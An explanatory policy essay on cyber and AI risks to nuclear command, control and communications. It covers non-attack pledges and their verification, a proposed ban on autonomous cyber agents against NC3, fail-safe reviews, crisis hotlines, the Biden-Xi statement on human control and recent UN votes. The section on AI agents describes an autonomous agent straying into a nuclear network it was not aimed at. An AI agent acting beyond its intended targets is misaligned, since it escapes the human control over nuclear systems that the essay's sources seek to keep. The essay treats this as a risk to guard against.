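A pledge not to attack NC3 addresses the fear of losing the ability to retaliate. Perkovich and colleagues describe several forms it could take. The two governments could agree on a general list of protected systems, such as command posts and early-warning satellites, or each could name some of its own. They could also promise to be careful without naming anything. If one side then found an intruder in an important part of its NC3, it would notify the government it suspected, which would have to withdraw or give a reassuring explanation. A wrongly accused government could help find the real culprit.

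A list of off-limits systems tells an opponent which ones matter most. Notification avoids this, but the victim has to reveal that it found the intruder, which may help the opponent hide the next one. A pledge that leaves out systems serving both nuclear and conventional forces misses much of the danger, but one that includes them would protect networks that an opponent would badly want to attack in a conventional war.

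If states pledge only not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command and control, spying is still allowed, and a government that finds foreign code in its systems has to work out what the code is for. A pledge that also banned spying would be easier to check, because any intrusion would break it. But governments would find it harder to accept, because they would lose a source of intelligence that might show, during a crisis, that an opponent is not preparing to fire.

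Perkovich and colleagues also consider a pledge that applies only in peacetime. Attacks on well-protected networks usually take long preparation, so a state that stayed out of its rival's NC3 in peacetime would have little ability to attack it when war began.

A narrower promise could cover only satellites, banning *spoofing* (sending false signals) but allowing *jamming* (blocking real ones). This would address the more deceptive danger, false data, while restricting military operations less than a broader promise would.

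### Whether such promises are worth anything

The American specialists in the Carnegie project mostly thought a pledge to stay out of core NC3 was inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, did not want to give up ways of stopping its missiles, and doubted that it would keep its word. The Chinese participants generally welcomed the idea. They suggested that China was not inclined to attack American NC3 anyway, because they doubted it could do so as effectively as the United States could attack China's. From the American point of view, the United States would therefore have given up more than China by making the pledge.

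The roles reversed when the group discussed controlling third parties, such as hackers operating from a country's territory. The Americans favoured a commitment, while the Chinese doubted that one was feasible in the current political climate. Chinese officials think trust has to come before concrete steps, while American officials think concrete steps create trust.

Compliance is also hard to observe. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot search every government computer for an exploit. Operations against NC3 depend on deception, so a pledge would require honesty from agencies that specialise in deceiving. A government that kept its pledge would have no good way to prove it. Cimbala adds that negotiators would have to establish whether each state controls the civilian hackers on its territory.

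Acton concedes that nobody could verify a pledge in the traditional way but thinks states could enforce it. Each would keep searching its own networks, and a state that cheated would risk the victim finding the intrusion and responding in kind. How well this works depends on the chance of detection. Suppose an undetected intrusion gains the intruder 10 units. If the victim detects half of all intrusions, cheating is worthwhile only if the loss from getting caught is less than 10 units. If the victim detects one in ten, cheating is worthwhile as long as that loss is less than 90. A pledge would therefore restrain clumsy intruders more than skilled ones, unless defenders get much better at finding the skilled ones.

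Some evidence suggests that promises to limit cyber operations can work. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal companies' secrets to give their own firms an advantage. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency assessed that Chinese cyber activity was at "lower volumes" than before the agreement and was aimed mostly at defence contractors and at technology and communications firms. Acton infers that China had largely stopped commercial theft, and expects states to have a stronger incentive to comply when the aim is to prevent nuclear war.

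The comparison with trade-secret theft is encouraging but loose. Stolen designs can turn up in a competitor's product, but dormant code in a launch network may leave no visible sign for years. Governments also value access to an enemy's nuclear command far more than most trade secrets.

A pledge could still be useful even if governments would break it in an all-out war. Perkovich and colleagues accept that leaders who had decided on such a war would probably not hold back. They aim to prevent escalation that neither side wants. It may be enough for agencies to stay away from NC3 in peacetime, because there would then be less foreign code for a frightened official to find in a crisis.

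Acton admits that his proposals "almost certainly" fall far short of the problem, but he also points to how nuclear arms control developed. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, and decades later their inspectors were counting warheads on each other's missiles. That precedent has weakened since he wrote, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired.

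### Keeping AI agents away from NC3

Just Security proposes that states promise not to use highly autonomous cyber agents against NC3. It considers a complete ban unlikely because the agents would be too valuable. In March 2026 the White House promised in its cyber strategy to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defence and disruption. Negotiations on physical autonomous weapons are not encouraging either. The latest round of UN talks ended in November without a firm commitment to restrict them, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

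States would give up less under a ban on agents that covered only NC3, since a careful government would already hesitate to use an unpredictable agent there. However, the ban would not stop an agent from entering a nuclear network by accident while attacking something else. To prevent that, the agent's owner would have to make it stop whenever it reached a system it could not identify, which would also make it less useful. The ban would still allow a human team to carry out the same operation, and investigators might not be able to tell from the traces whether an agent or a human team was responsible.

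### Changing the networks

A state can also make its own networks less dangerous to attack by separating nuclear from conventional systems. Separation is expensive and gives a deliberate attacker clearer targets, but it would make a pledge much easier to write. The two sides could protect a nuclear-only satellite without also protecting the enemy's conventional army. An opponent could see that a separate satellite exists, but not which messages it carries.

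Dispersed networks with several kinds of equipment require no trust in the opponent, but *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes their complexity as a drawback. Perkovich and colleagues distinguish robustness (keeping intruders out) from resilience (recovering quickly once they get in). Even defensive improvements can worry a rival. One Chinese participant said that resilience measures meant to offset the other side's nuclear capability would look like a threat, but still recommended isolation, secure supply chains and backups.

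### Fail-safe reviews

A *fail-safe review* is an independent, periodic examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Congress has required one that covers cyber operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

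These reviews are useful even if no other country conducts one, because fixing a fault makes a false alarm less likely for everyone. But reviewers need access to closely guarded secrets, and foreign governments cannot check what the reviewers found or whether anyone acted on it. Suitable reviewers are also scarce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that specialists at a February 2026 meeting described the same gap.

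A state that reviews only its own weaknesses would miss the danger from its operations abroad. The American specialists in the Carnegie project wanted cyber and nuclear officials to jointly study how operations against Chinese NC3 might go wrong, and to rehearse the results in tabletop exercises. Cimbala also recommends frequent wargames, but warns that other states might mistake them for preparation to attack.

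### Links that work in a crisis

Leaders who want to end a conflict need a way to talk that does not depend on the networks under attack. Perkovich and colleagues note that the Pentagon and China's defence ministry already have a hotline, which they could use for cyber incidents involving NC3. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, has a more ambitious proposal called CATALINK. The institute, for which Cortino wrote *IST at STRATCOM* (2026), describes CATALINK on its website as a "resilient global communications system" meant to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating.

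Such a link could make it more likely that a message arrives and that the recipient knows who sent it, but it could not show that the sender is sincere. It would still help with misunderstandings that have a simple explanation, such as a missile brigade that has lost contact or code that has spread too far.

As with sensors, having several links helps only if they fail for different reasons. If each of three links has a 30% chance of failing in a war, and the failures are independent, all three fail about 3% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that one attack disables them all, the figure rises to nearly 8%. Using different equipment would help more than adding a fourth link of the same kind, which would reduce the figure only to about 6%.

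Unlike a pledge, a crisis link can be tested every day by both governments, and neither has to give up a weapon or a source of intelligence to have it. The link also need not be fast. A participant at the February meeting argued that slow human diplomacy can calm a crisis because it gives people time to hold back. The remaining difficulty is political, since a link is useless if the leader at the other end does not answer.

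### What Biden and Xi agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser said this was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

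The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not restrict AI in early warning, intelligence or the planning of nuclear options, and it does not define human control. A president with two minutes to act on an AI system's false report of an attack would still be making the decision. The statement also does not address cyber operations against NC3, by people or by AI agents, and it includes no means of verification. Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks at the same meeting, but the readout mentions only those on civilian infrastructure.

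The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had gone further. It committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" could cover some of the systems that assess an attack. The current administration relies on the 2018 review, which has no such sentence.

Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the two countries put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but that he "wouldn't call it an agreement". Chris McGuire, another former official, objects to summarising it as "no AI in NC3", because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning. The statement was probably possible because it was so narrow that neither government had to give up anything it was known to want.

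### What governments have accepted and rejected since

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This demand covers much more than the decision to fire. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained.

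The United States voted against it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia also opposed a separate resolution on military AI, which passed 167 to 5. The American delegation said the second resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. A government can hold that view and still keep people in charge of its own weapons, so the votes are better evidence of which commitments these states will make than of how they control their weapons.

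Diplomacy has continued on both AI and cyber operations. The UN General Assembly put AI in nuclear command systems on the agenda for its 2026 session, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The United States joined the consensus on a UN cybersecurity resolution and recognised the significance of the Global Mechanism, a new permanent forum for such talks, but objected to extra costs, according to its *Explanation of vote*. In December 2026, 75 countries that have no nuclear weapons and are committed to abolishing them called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

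The General Assembly's nuclear resolution and the Biden-Xi statement both concern how a state runs its own nuclear forces, so neither would stop a government from hacking into another state's nuclear command systems.
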